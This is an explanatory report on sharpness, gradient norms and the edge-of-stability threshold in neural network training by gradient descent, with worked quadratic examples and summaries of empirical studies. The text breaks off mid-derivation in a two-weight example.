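# Does gradient descent drift toward sharper regions? Sharpness and gradient norms during neural network training

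## What are sharpness and gradient norm, and when is gradient descent stable?

Gradient descent is the basic procedure for training a neural network. It starts with random weights (the network's adjustable numbers, often millions of them), finds the small change that would reduce the network's error fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. How large a step is safe depends on how strongly the error surface bends. Sharpness is the strongest upward bend at a given point. Researchers have found that it usually rises during training until it reaches a limit that depends on the step size.

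### Loss, gradients and steps

Write $w$ for the list of all the weights. Each training example has a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse, such as the squared gap between the output and the right answer. The training loss $L(w)$ is the average of these numbers over the whole training set. Its gradient $\nabla L(w)$ holds one partial derivative per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The length of that vector, the loss-gradient norm $\|\nabla L(w)\|$, is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent goes the other way:

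$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, also called the learning rate.

This is full-batch gradient descent, because every step uses the gradient over all the training data. In practice, people almost always train real networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses the gradient on a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. The minibatch gradient equals the full-batch gradient on average, but its error varies from step to step. The full-batch version is useful for research because it has no such noise. The same starting point always gives the same path, and if the loss rises on some step, random sampling can't be the cause.

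As $\eta$ shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys the differential equation $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$. Time along this curve corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$, so 100 steps at $\eta = 0.01$ and 50 steps at $\eta = 0.02$ both take gradient descent to time 1. The loss never rises along gradient flow, because its rate of change is $-\|\nabla L\|^2$. With finite steps the loss can rise, because the slope can change during a step.

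### Steepness and curvature

The simplest case is a parabola in one variable, $L(x) = \frac{1}{2}Sx^2$. Its slope at $x$ is $Sx$, so the gradient has length $S|x|$, and its second derivative is $S$ everywhere. The gradient is zero at the minimum however large $S$ is, and it can be smaller near the minimum of a sharp parabola than far from the minimum of a shallow one. For example, the gradient is 0.2 when $S = 20$ and $x = 0.01$, but 1 when $S = 1$ and $x = 1$. So we can't infer from shrinking gradients alone whether the curvature shrank too.

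Sharpness and gradient norm are related. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) show in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization* that if the loss is quadratic within a distance $\rho$ of a minimum, the largest gradient norm in that neighbourhood is $\rho$ times the largest curvature. Curvature is the rate at which steepness increases as one moves away from the minimum.

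With many weights there are many directions in which to bend. The Hessian $H(w)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss; its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ records how the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. Because the matrix is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and along each of them the surface bends, locally, like a parabola whose curvature is the matching eigenvalue. (A negative eigenvalue means the surface bends downward there.) Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue:

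$$S(w) = \lambda_{\max}(H(w)).$$

The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has $10^{14}$ entries, too many to write out in practice. Researchers instead find its top eigenvector with iterative methods that repeatedly multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming the full matrix. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that these methods can need hundreds of iterations and sometimes fail to converge, so most studies have stayed at around ten million parameters.

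The word "sharpness" is a trap for anyone reading across this literature. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, reserve it strictly for the top eigenvalue of the training-loss Hessian, and add that they claim no link between that number and how well a network does on new data. Others use it for different things:

- *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines sharpness as the rise in loss when someone perturbs the weights, either on average over random perturbations or for the worst perturbation of a given size.
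- Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, compare four measures: the trace of the Hessian (the sum of all its eigenvalues), the top eigenvalue, and a version of each that uses perturbations of finite size. They also rescale the Hessian by the magnitudes of the weights first.
- Kalra and colleagues define a "critical sharpness", $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest step size at which the next step would raise the loss. Measuring it takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no Hessian at all.
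- *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several versions of the stability condition, among them one for optimizers that rescale the gradient, where the relevant eigenvalues are those of a rescaled Hessian.

These measures often move together, but a result about one may not hold for another. In this report, "sharpness" without a qualifier means the top eigenvalue of the full-batch Hessian.

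### The threshold $2/\eta$

On the parabola, gradient descent is easy to follow exactly. The gradient is $Sx$, so the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t,$$

and after $t$ steps $x_t = (1-\eta S)^t x_0$. Everything depends on the factor $1 - \eta S$. If $\eta S$ is below 1, the iterate creeps toward the minimum from one side. At exactly 1 it lands on the minimum in a single step. Between 1 and 2 the factor is negative, so each step overshoots to the other side of the valley, but lands closer than it began. Above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. The boundary case $\eta S = 2$ is a perpetual bounce between $x_0$ and $-x_0$, which Beneventano (2026), in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, describes as a period-two orbit. Gradient descent on a parabola therefore converges only if

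$$S < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Take $S = 20$ and start at $x = 1$, where the loss is 10.

| Step size $\eta$ | Threshold $2/\eta$ | Factor $1-\eta S$ | Distance from minimum after 10 steps | Loss after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 20 | −1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 383 |

Changing the step size by about a fifth turns a run that has nearly converged into one that diverges. Gradient flow on the same parabola follows $x_0e^{-St}$, which converges for every positive $S$, and faster for larger $S$. High curvature therefore causes divergence only when combined with steps of finite length, which is why the stability limit contains $\eta$.

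On a quadratic in several dimensions with Hessian $A$, each step multiplies the component of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a_i$ by $1 - \eta a_i$, independently of the other components. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional bowl whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At $\eta = 0.09$ the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, so both components shrink. At $\eta = 0.11$ they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the second run converges slightly faster than the first along the shallow direction but diverges along the sharp one. A single eigenvalue above the threshold $2/\eta$ is enough to cause divergence, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue.

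The example also shows why one might use a step size near the stability limit. The sharp direction caps the step size, which slows progress along the shallow direction. At $\eta = 0.09$, 39% of the original distance along the shallow direction remains after ten steps.

A run that started with exactly zero error along the sharp eigenvector would not diverge, but a random start has probability zero of doing this. Along a direction of negative curvature, the factor $1 - \eta a_i$ exceeds 1 for every step size, so the iterate moves away without oscillating. This is a different kind of instability, which does not depend on the $2/\eta$ threshold.

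### From a quadratic to a network

The training loss of a neural network is not a quadratic. Near any point $w$, though, a second-order Taylor expansion gives one that matches it closely for small displacements $d$:

$$L(w+d) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H(w)\, d.$$

The curvature matrix of this local quadratic is the Hessian at $w$. If $S(w)$ exceeds $2/\eta$, gradient descent on the quadratic would oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude.

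Cohen and colleagues tested whether the real loss behaves like its local quadratic approximation. They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. At chosen steps, they fixed the quadratic approximation at the current weights and continued gradient descent on it instead of on the real loss. In the run with cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) and $\eta = 2/60$, they did this at steps 200, 400 and 600, while the sharpness was still below the threshold of 60, and the two loss curves almost coincided. The curves no longer matched once the sharpness had passed the threshold.

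### The classical guarantee

Optimization theory has a result about a single step that doesn't need the loss to be quadratic. Suppose the curvature is at most $S$ everywhere along the step. Put $d = -\eta\nabla L$ into the expansion above. The linear term lowers the loss by $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, and the curvature can give back at most $\frac{1}{2}\eta^2 S\|\nabla L\|^2$. Together:

$$L(w_t) - L(w_{t+1}) \;\ge\; \frac{\eta}{2}\,(2 - \eta S)\,\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2.$$

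This is the descent lemma, which *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) states in an equivalent form. The bracket is positive exactly when $\eta < 2/S$, the same condition as for the parabola. The guaranteed drop is largest at $\eta = 1/S$, the source of an old rule of thumb for choosing step sizes.

The lemma also constrains gradient norms. If the loss has a lower bound and every step reduces it by an amount proportional to $\|\nabla L\|^2$, the gradients must eventually become small, or the loss would fall below that bound (textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). Small gradients do not imply a loss close to the best achievable (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). The argument also requires the exact gradient, so it does not apply as it stands to the noisy gradient estimates of SGD (lecture notes *Machine Learning*, 2025).

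It is easy to read more into the guarantee than it contains. Sharpness below $2/\eta$ along the whole step ensures that the loss falls, but sharpness above $2/\eta$ does not ensure that it rises. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, writes the change exactly. If $d_t = w_{t+1} - w_t$ is the step, then

$$L(w_{t+1}) - L(w_t) = -\frac{\|d_t\|^2}{2\eta}\left(2 - \eta\,\tilde r_t\right),$$

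where $\tilde r_t$ is the curvature in the direction of the step, averaged along the step with more weight on its beginning. The loss falls when this directional curvature is below $2/\eta$. Sharpness is the worst case over all directions, and the step may point somewhere milder. On a quadratic, the directional curvature is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector.

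A falling loss is weak evidence that a run is stable. In the earlier bowl with eigenvalues 20 and 1, the step size 0.11 is unstable. If the sharp direction holds a tenth of the gradient's squared length at the start, the directional curvature is $0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$, far below the threshold of 18.2, and the loss falls for eight steps. During those steps the sharp component grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and the shallow one shrinks, until the gradient lies almost entirely along the sharp direction and the loss rises on the ninth step.

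These results suggested a simple explanation of why gradient descent works on neural networks. The stable region is the set of weights where $S(w) \le 2/\eta$. If training stays inside it, the descent lemma applies at every step and the loss falls steadily. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the picture that traditional analyses suggest. Those analyses usually assume that curvature is bounded everywhere, but a bound near the path is enough. This expectation was reasonable, and theorists built on it. Several convergence proofs for neural networks conclude that the full-batch loss decreases at every step.

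### What the Hessian of a network is made of

For a network, the Hessian has a structure that makes changes in sharpness much easier to interpret. Take a network with a single output $z_i = h(x_i; w)$ on example $i$. Let $g_i = \nabla_w h(x_i; w)$ be the output gradient, which records how the output responds to each weight before any loss function enters. By the chain rule the loss gradient is the average of $\ell'(z_i)\,g_i$, where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Differentiating once more gives two terms:

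$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell''(z_i)\, g_i g_i^\top \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'(z_i)\, \nabla_w^2 h(x_i; w).$$

The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Its factor $g_i g_i^\top$ is large when small changes in the weights change the output a lot, and $\ell''$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. The second sum contains the curvature of the output with respect to the weights, $\nabla_w^2 h$, weighted by $\ell'$, which for the common losses measures how wrong the output is.

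For squared loss, $\ell = \frac{1}{2}(z-y)^2$, where $y$ is the right answer, so $\ell' = z - y$ and $\ell'' = 1$. The Gauss-Newton matrix is then the average of $g_i g_i^\top$, which depends only on the output gradients. With a single training example, its top eigenvalue is $\|g\|^2$, while the loss-gradient norm is $|z-y|\,\|g\|$. As the network fits the example, the error $z - y$ and the loss gradient go to zero, but the sharpness stays at $\|g\|^2$, just as a parabola has zero slope at the bottom whatever its curvature.

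Cross-entropy adds a moving part. With two classes, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct one, $\ell'' = p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 for a coin-flip prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence, so growing confidence can pull the sharpness down even while output gradients keep growing. With $k$ classes the network has $k$ scores, the output gradients become the rows of a matrix $J_i$, and the Gauss-Newton term for one example is

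$$J_i^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\right) J_i,$$

where $p_i$ now lists the probabilities of all the classes. Reading from the right, $J_i$ turns a change of weights into a change of scores, the bracket measures how much the loss bends in response, and $J_i^\top$ carries the result back to the weights. *DOME* (2025), a paper on filtering noise out of SGD, calls the bracket the softmax covariance matrix. It is the covariance of a label drawn at random from the network's own predictions, which is why it fades as those predictions become certain.

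The second sum vanishes when the network fits the data exactly, and many authors drop it. That leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is what the Hessian would be if the network were linear in its weights. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, object that the second sum is the only part with any information about the network's second derivatives. They found that ignoring it gives wrong predictions about some training methods that penalize gradients or curvature. For the top eigenvalue alone, the approximation holds up well. Cohen and colleagues tracked the leading eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix through classification runs on CIFAR-10 and found them nearly equal, and *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) cites the same close match across a large number of practical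 settings. This is an observation about trained networks, not a theorem, but it means that when sharpness rises substantially, the output gradients are the first place to look for the cause.

Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness during full-batch training and found that it tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$, then hovers at or just above that value, the edge of the region where classical theory predicted training would remain. However, Litman summarizes work arguing that gradient descent has a built-in bias toward flat minima, and Beneventano points to experiments since 2016 in which smaller minibatches led to flatter minima.

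## Does full-batch gradient descent move toward sharper regions?

On most of the networks that researchers have tested, full-batch gradient descent moves toward sharper regions as long as the sharpness is below $2/\eta$. The main evidence comes from runs in which Cohen and colleagues chose step sizes so small that the sharpness never reached this threshold, so instability did not affect how the sharpness changed.

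### A small network far below the threshold

Their base case is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units and tanh activations (a smooth S-shaped function applied to each unit's output). They trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using squared loss, with a target output of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. The step size was $2/600$, which puts the threshold at 600, and training stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly. The sharpness rose throughout the run, apart from a brief dip at the start. With cross-entropy loss, it also rose but then fell near the end.

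When Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against time (steps times $\eta$), the curves for different step sizes coincided until each reached its own $2/\eta$. To see whether the weights also coincided, they computed the gradient flow path with a Runge-Kutta method, a standard way to solve differential equations numerically, and measured how far gradient descent was from it at matching times. For networks with smooth activations, the distance stayed close to zero until the sharpness crossed $2/\eta$, and started to grow right afterwards. Theory guarantees such a match only in the limit of infinitely small steps, so the match at these step sizes is an empirical finding. It also means that the rise in sharpness isn't a side effect of taking finite steps, since gradient flow, which always moves straight down the loss surface, also enters sharper regions on these networks.

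Some networks left the gradient flow path at the start of training, but their sharpness still rose. Several of these networks used ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero.

Cohen and colleagues also trained the tanh network at $\eta = 2/200$ until its sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the step size to $2/300$ at step 6,000. The sharpness started rising again at once and stopped near 300. They got the same result with cross-entropy loss and with a convolutional network.

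### Earlier sightings

Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work that had observed parts of this pattern. In 2018, Xing and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss unevenly and bounces between the walls of a valley. The same year, Wu and colleagues measured the sharpness at the points where full-batch training ended and found values approximately equal to $2/\eta$, although stability only requires a value below $2/\eta$. This was a puzzle at the time, but it makes sense if the sharpness rises until something stops it.

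Kopitkov and Indelman (2020) trained a network on squared loss with full batches and tracked the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the output gradients of different training examples. The eigenvalue rose and then leveled off at $2/\eta$. For squared loss, this kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the eigenvalue they plotted was close to the sharpness.

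Jastrzębski and colleagues had meanwhile seen sharpness rise early in SGD training to a peak that depended on the step size and batch size. In 2020 they proposed a simplified model of this. It assumed, among other things, that sharpness grows while training is stable and shrinks when it is unstable. In the full-batch case their stability condition reduces to the $2/\eta$ threshold, so these two assumptions predict that sharpness will rise to $2/\eta$ and stay there. Cohen and colleagues credit them with the conjecture. But Jastrzębski and colleagues ran no full-batch experiments, and their formula does not fit the measurements well outside the full-batch case.

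### From toy problems to standard networks

A single small network would not establish much, so Cohen and colleagues trained eleven architectures on the same 5,000 images. Five were fully connected networks, each with a different activation function, and six were convolutional networks that combined three activation functions with two kinds of pooling. They trained nearly every architecture with both losses. Along the Runge-Kutta path, the sharpness tended to rise throughout, except for the late fall under cross-entropy.

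They then trained networks on two other tasks, and the sharpness rose in both. In the first, a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) learned to predict the next word in the WikiText-2 collection of articles. This run is weaker evidence than the others, because they lacked the compute to train to completion and measured the sharpness on only 2,500 training examples. In the second, a 20-layer linear network (one with no activation functions, so its output is a product of matrices applied to the input) learned a random linear map from 50 data points.

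The most instructive toy problem is fitting a network with one hidden layer of 100 tanh units to 20 points on a Chebyshev polynomial, a curve that crosses zero as many times as its degree. Along gradient flow, the sharpness rose by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. The architecture and the number of points were the same each time, so the size of the rise depends on the function the network has to learn.

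The rise was very large for standard image-recognition networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Two of the three networks in the table use batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's values across a group of examples to a standard mean and spread. The last two columns give the number of steps needed to reach the training accuracy in the fourth column.

| Network | Initial sharpness | Highest sharpness on the gradient flow path | Training accuracy when the run stopped | Steps at the largest stable step size | Steps at a large step size |
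|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalisation | about 6.4 | 2,227.6 | 99% | 16,622 | 329 ($\eta = 0.16$) |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 37.1% | 9,876 | 355 ($\eta = 0.16$) |
| ResNet with it | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | 26,923 | 99 ($\eta = 2.0$) |

The second and third runs stopped early because the Runge-Kutta method has to take tiny steps where sharpness is high, and continuing would have taken too much computation. Their recorded peaks are therefore lower bounds. All the sharpness values were estimated from about a tenth of the training images, but the approximation error can hardly explain increases of several hundredfold.

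### The cost of staying stable

The first row of the table shows why the rise matters to anyone who has to choose a step size. To keep the VGG with batch normalisation below the threshold for the whole of training, the step size has to be under

$$\frac{2}{2227.6} \approx 0.000897.$$

Gradient flow reaches 99% accuracy at time 14.91. On this network, gradient descent closely follows the gradient flow path while it is stable, and each step advances time by $\eta$, so a stable run takes at least $14.91/0.000897 \approx 16{,}622$ steps. (Cohen and colleagues also give the finishing time as 15.66, which would raise the minimum to about 17,500 steps.) At $\eta = 0.16$, the same network reached 99% accuracy in 329 steps, about 50 times fewer.

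At $\eta = 0.16$ the threshold is 12.5, only twice the initial sharpness, so the fast run spends nearly all of its time at that threshold. This slows its progress per unit of time, and it takes $329 \times 0.16 \approx 53$ units where gradient flow needs 15. But each of its steps is 178 times longer than a stable one, so it still needs fewer steps.

If the sharpness had stayed at its initial 6.4, every step size up to 0.31 would have been stable, and the descent lemma would have covered this run at any step size people would want to use. Because the sharpness instead rises by a factor of 350, the lemma covers only step sizes too small for anyone to choose.

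On the small tanh network, Cohen and colleagues tried shortening the steps as the sharpness grew, resetting the step size to $1/S$ throughout training, which is the old rule of thumb from the descent lemma. The loss fell on every step, but the network trained more slowly than with a step size fixed at $1/S$ for the initial sharpness, even though the fixed step size soon became unstable. A more aggressive rule, $1.9/S$, was also slower than its fixed counterpart. These comparisons cover only one network, and the slowdown from keeping training stable varies a great deal. With cross-entropy loss, the small network took 3,700 steps at a stable step size and 1,000 at a larger one, which is inconvenient but not prohibitive.

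In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) called progressive sharpening the "signature property" of deep learning. He reasoned that this steady rise in sharpness toward the threshold sets neural networks apart, whereas the feedback that keeps training from diverging at the threshold follows from a general Taylor expansion and should apply to gradient descent on many kinds of function.

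### Where sharpness falls or hardly rises

The dip at the start of training is common, especially with squared loss, and usually slight. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) connects it to the size of the weights. In a shallow network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the sharpness becomes approximately $\|W_1\|_2^2 + \|W_2\|_2^2$, where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The weights shrink at first, while the network's output turns toward the labels, and later grow. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes an analysis of an even simpler model, a two-layer linear network, in which sharpness falls, levels off, rises, and finally hovers at the threshold.

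Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with batch normalisation on squared loss, using gradient flow. Its sharpness was high at initialisation, dropped steeply as soon as training began, and never returned to its initial value. They saw this only when they combined batch normalisation with squared loss, and they don't explain it. Anyone who compared only the first and last weights of that run would conclude that it had moved to a flatter region.

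#### The late fall under cross-entropy

Sharpness falls late in training because the factor $\ell''$ in the Gauss-Newton matrix shrinks as predictions become confident. With two classes, this factor equals $p(1-p)$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the probability of the correct class and the margin $m$ is the network's score in favour of that class. Once the network classifies an example correctly, gradient descent can reduce the loss further just by increasing the margin, and the easiest way to increase every margin at once is to scale up the final layer.

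Suppose an example has a margin of 2, and the final layer's weights grow by a factor of 2.5, which makes the margin 5. The output gradients with respect to the earlier layers also grow by a factor of 2.5, so their squares, which enter the Gauss-Newton matrix, grow by a factor of 6.25. But $\ell''$ falls by a factor of about 16, from 0.105 to 0.0066, so the example's contribution to the curvature falls by more than half.

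Cohen and colleagues checked this on a network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars. Near the end of training, the margins of ten sample images all rose, their $\ell''$ values all fell, and the sharpness fell too. When they left $\ell''$ out of the matrix, its top eigenvalue rose until the end of training without dipping. They found the same for a network trained on all ten classes.

The factor $\ell''$ can also push the sharpness up. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the starting weights and the step size, the sharpness of a tiny classifier trained on data that no straight line can separate increases at every step until it passes $2/\eta$. In this setting, the margins move toward zero, where $\ell''$ is largest. The proof covers a very small model with a specially chosen start, but it shows that a rise in sharpness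 under cross-entropy needn't come from the output gradients.

#### Wide networks, shallow networks and easy data

Cohen and colleagues also looked for conditions under which sharpness rises only slightly. They used gradient flow, so that instability could not stop the rise early, and compared the highest sharpness along each path.

Sharpness rose less in wider networks. The experiment used tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units each, trained with cross-entropy loss from five random starts per width. With a particular scaling of the weights, called the NTK parameterisation, the Hessian of an infinitely wide network does not change during training, so its sharpness can't rise. The measured ratio of peak to initial sharpness under this scaling moved toward 1 as width increased, as the theory predicts. The trend was similar with the standard scaling, although the results were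 too noisy to show whether it continued from 512 to 1,024 units.

Large networks can still sharpen. VGGs and ResNets of ordinary size showed huge increases in sharpness, so either the trend doesn't hold for those architectures or practical widths are still narrow by this standard. The loss function may matter too. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, repeated the width comparison with squared loss and did not find a consistent trend.

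Networks with four hidden layers sharpened more than networks with one under both losses, and networks sharpened more when trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. When a shallow network is trained on a small or easy dataset, sharpness may rise so little that gradient descent stays stable at a reasonable step size.

Changing the training objective can also reverse the trend. In adversarial training, each step uses inputs that an attack has altered slightly to raise the loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) found that the sharpness of this adversarial loss rises at first, as in ordinary training, but then oscillates while falling overall.

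### Normalisation with weight decay

Normalisation layers raise a more basic problem, because they make the sharpness depend on something that has no effect on the network's predictions. If one multiplies all the weights that feed into a normalisation layer by the same number, the layer divides that number out again. In a network where this holds for every weight, $L(cw) = L(w)$ for any $c > 0$, and differentiating twice gives

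$$\nabla^2 L(w) = \frac{1}{\|w\|^2}\,\nabla^2 L\!\left(\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right).$$

Doubling all the weights therefore cuts the sharpness to a quarter without changing any prediction. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) correct for this in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* by measuring the top Hessian eigenvalue after rescaling the weights to length 1, which they call spherical sharpness. Ordinary sharpness is spherical sharpness divided by $\|w\|^2$.

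They trained a fully scale-invariant VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. The 2021 experiments did not use weight decay. The network fitted every training image after about 680 steps. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and accuracy on new images rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and accuracy rose further, to 84.3%. When they removed weight decay, spherical sharpness stopped changing once the loss was small, and accuracy stayed at 66.4%. When they removed normalisation, accuracy was only 56.8%. Spherical sharpness isn't defined for a network without normalisation, so we can't tell from that run whether sharpness fell in any comparable sense.

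This is consistent with the 2021 findings, because ordinary sharpness can rise while spherical sharpness falls. For example, a spherical sharpness of 1,000 and a weight norm of 10 give an ordinary sharpness of $1000/100 = 10$. If weight decay halves the norm to 5 while the spherical sharpness falls by a fifth to 800, the ordinary sharpness more than triples to $800/25 = 32$.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, near a set of minima, gradient descent with weight decay on a scale-invariant loss drifts toward lower spherical sharpness. The gradients there are small, so weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the ordinary sharpness to about $2/\eta$. The weights then oscillate around the set of minima as they drift along it. The proof assumes that the product of the step size and the weight decay is small, and that training has already come close to a smooth set of minima. In their experiments,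 spherical sharpness also fell before training came that close, and at moderate step sizes. The argument depends on finite steps, because adding weight decay to gradient flow on a scale-invariant loss changes only how fast the direction of the weights moves along its path, and gradient flow is not biased toward minima with low spherical sharpness.

With normalisation and weight decay, whether training moves toward sharper regions depends on the measure of sharpness. The curvature that governs stability rises to the threshold, while the curvature corrected for the scale of the weights falls.

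### What decides how far the sharpness rises

Along gradient flow the chain rule gives an exact condition for a rise. Since $dw/dt = -\nabla L$, the sharpness changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\langle \nabla L(w), \nabla S(w)\rangle,$$

as long as the top eigenvalue is unique. It rises whenever the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. The formula doesn't explain why that should be the usual case in neural networks, which is a question about the causes of sharpening. Recent studies have made some progress on the narrower matter of how large the rise will be and when one should expect to see it.

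Yoo and colleagues give a way to estimate the size of the rise from the training data. They measure what they call the difficulty of a dataset. Split the inputs into perpendicular directions, and let $\sigma_i$ be the strength of the inputs along direction $i$ (a singular value of the data matrix) and $d_i$ the matching component of the labels. The difficulty is

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

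This is the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a plain linear model could fit the data exactly. It is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs hardly vary. For a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit and layers of balanced size, they prove that the sharpness at any solution with zero loss is at least

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_1^2\sqrt{Q} + \frac{d_1^2}{\sqrt{Q}}\right),$$

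where $N$ is the number of examples, and they prove an upper bound of nearly the same form. With $N = 100$, $\sigma_1 = d_1 = 10$ and no other label component, $Q$ is 1 and the sharpness is 2. Now add a label component of just 3 along a direction where the inputs have strength 1. $Q$ jumps to 10 and the sharpness at the solution goes up to about 3.5.

On two-class subsets of CIFAR-10, a house-number dataset and a spoken-command dataset, $Q$ increased with the number of examples. This fits the finding that larger datasets produce more sharpening. Yoo and colleagues report that $Q$ also helps predict the degree of sharpening in larger fully connected networks with nonlinear activations, though they have no proof for these networks.

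*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* makes the stronger claim that progressive sharpening does not always happen, and that whether it does depends on the initial sharpness and the effective step size. The effective step size $h$ is $\eta$ multiplied by the total weight that the optimizer eventually gives to each gradient. For plain gradient descent, $h = \eta$. The usual form of momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. With a decay factor of 0.9, each gradient eventually gets a total weight of 10, so $h = 10\eta$.

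The experiments covered a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. Those on the fully connected network compared ten optimizers, with step sizes from $10^{-7}$ to 1 and 200,000 steps per run. The batches were large, at 4,096 images, but were not the full dataset. Plotted against $h$, the final sharpness for all ten optimizers followed nearly the same curve until each optimizer reached its own stability limit. The final sharpness was below its initial value at small $h$, rose above it at intermediate $h$, and fell in proportion to $1/h$ at large $h$. The paper concludes that sharpening occurs only when the sharpness settles above its initial value, and that the network and $h$ together determine whether it does.

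The threshold already implies this at large $h$. For plain gradient descent, if $2/\eta$ is lower than the initial sharpness, the run starts out unstable and can't settle at a sharper point. The result at small $h$ is harder to interpret because every run had the same number of steps. At $h = 10^{-7}$, 200,000 steps cover only 0.02 units of time, so the run may have ended during the early dip. The sharpness curves at small $h$ support that reading. They nearly coincide when plotted against time, which means that these runs follow the same path for different lengths of time. Much of the apparent effect of step size at small $h$ is therefore probably due to how long training lasted.

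For large language models, the evidence comes from substitutes for Hessian sharpness that take less compute. Kalra and colleagues applied their own measure, critical sharpness, to saved copies of OLMo-2, an openly published language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that it kept rising through training. However, critical sharpness measures curvature only in the direction of the step, so it misses increases in directions where the gradient has only a small component. They showed this on a small network trained with full-batch gradient descent, where Hessian sharpness rose gradually while critical sharpness stayed almost constant for a while and then jumped to the threshold.

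Developers of language models also tend to reduce the step size during training, which raises the threshold. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) used a proxy to estimate sharpness in saved copies of five language models, adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. By this proxy, which the study checked against true sharpness on a model with 14 million parameters, the models became sharper as the step size fell. The small tanh network also became sharper when Cohen and colleagues cut its step size at step 6,000.

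## Why does sharpness rise during training?

Along gradient flow, sharpness changes at the rate $dS/dt = -\langle \nabla S, \nabla L\rangle$, so whether it rises depends on the angle between the two gradients. When the weights move slightly, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian changes, to first order, by as much as the curvature along the current top eigenvector $u$. This gives $\nabla S = \nabla^3 L(u,u)$, where $\nabla^3 L$ contains the third derivatives of the loss. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* takes this identity from Damian and colleagues. On a quadratic loss the third derivatives are zero, so sharpness stays constant.

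In most neural networks, the downhill direction points partly toward higher sharpness for much of training, which makes the rate positive. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Two unrelated directions in a space of ten million weights are almost perpendicular, and their inner product is as likely to be negative as positive. Yoo and colleagues point out that the self-stabilization theory of the edge of stability assumes the tendency toward higher sharpness rather than deriving it.

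### A network with two weights

A network with two weights $a$ and $b$, one input equal to 1 and a target of 1 already shows the rise. Its output is $ab$, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

The output gradient is $(b, a)$, because the effect of each weight on the output is proportional to the other weight. Start both weights at 0.1. By symmetry gradient flow keeps them equal, so write $s$ for their common value, which grows from 0.1 to 1. The Hessian is

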